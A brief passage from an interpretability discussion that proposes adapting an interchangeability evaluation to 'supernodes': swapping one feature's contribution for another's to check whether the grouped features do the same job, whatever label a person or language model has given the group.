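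The paper proposes an evaluation that measures whether a model's components are functionally interchangeable, without needing an expert explanation. Researchers could adapt this to supernodes by replacing one member's contribution with an equally strong contribution from another member. If the features do the same job on the prompt, the model's answer should barely change, whatever name a person or a language model has given the group.
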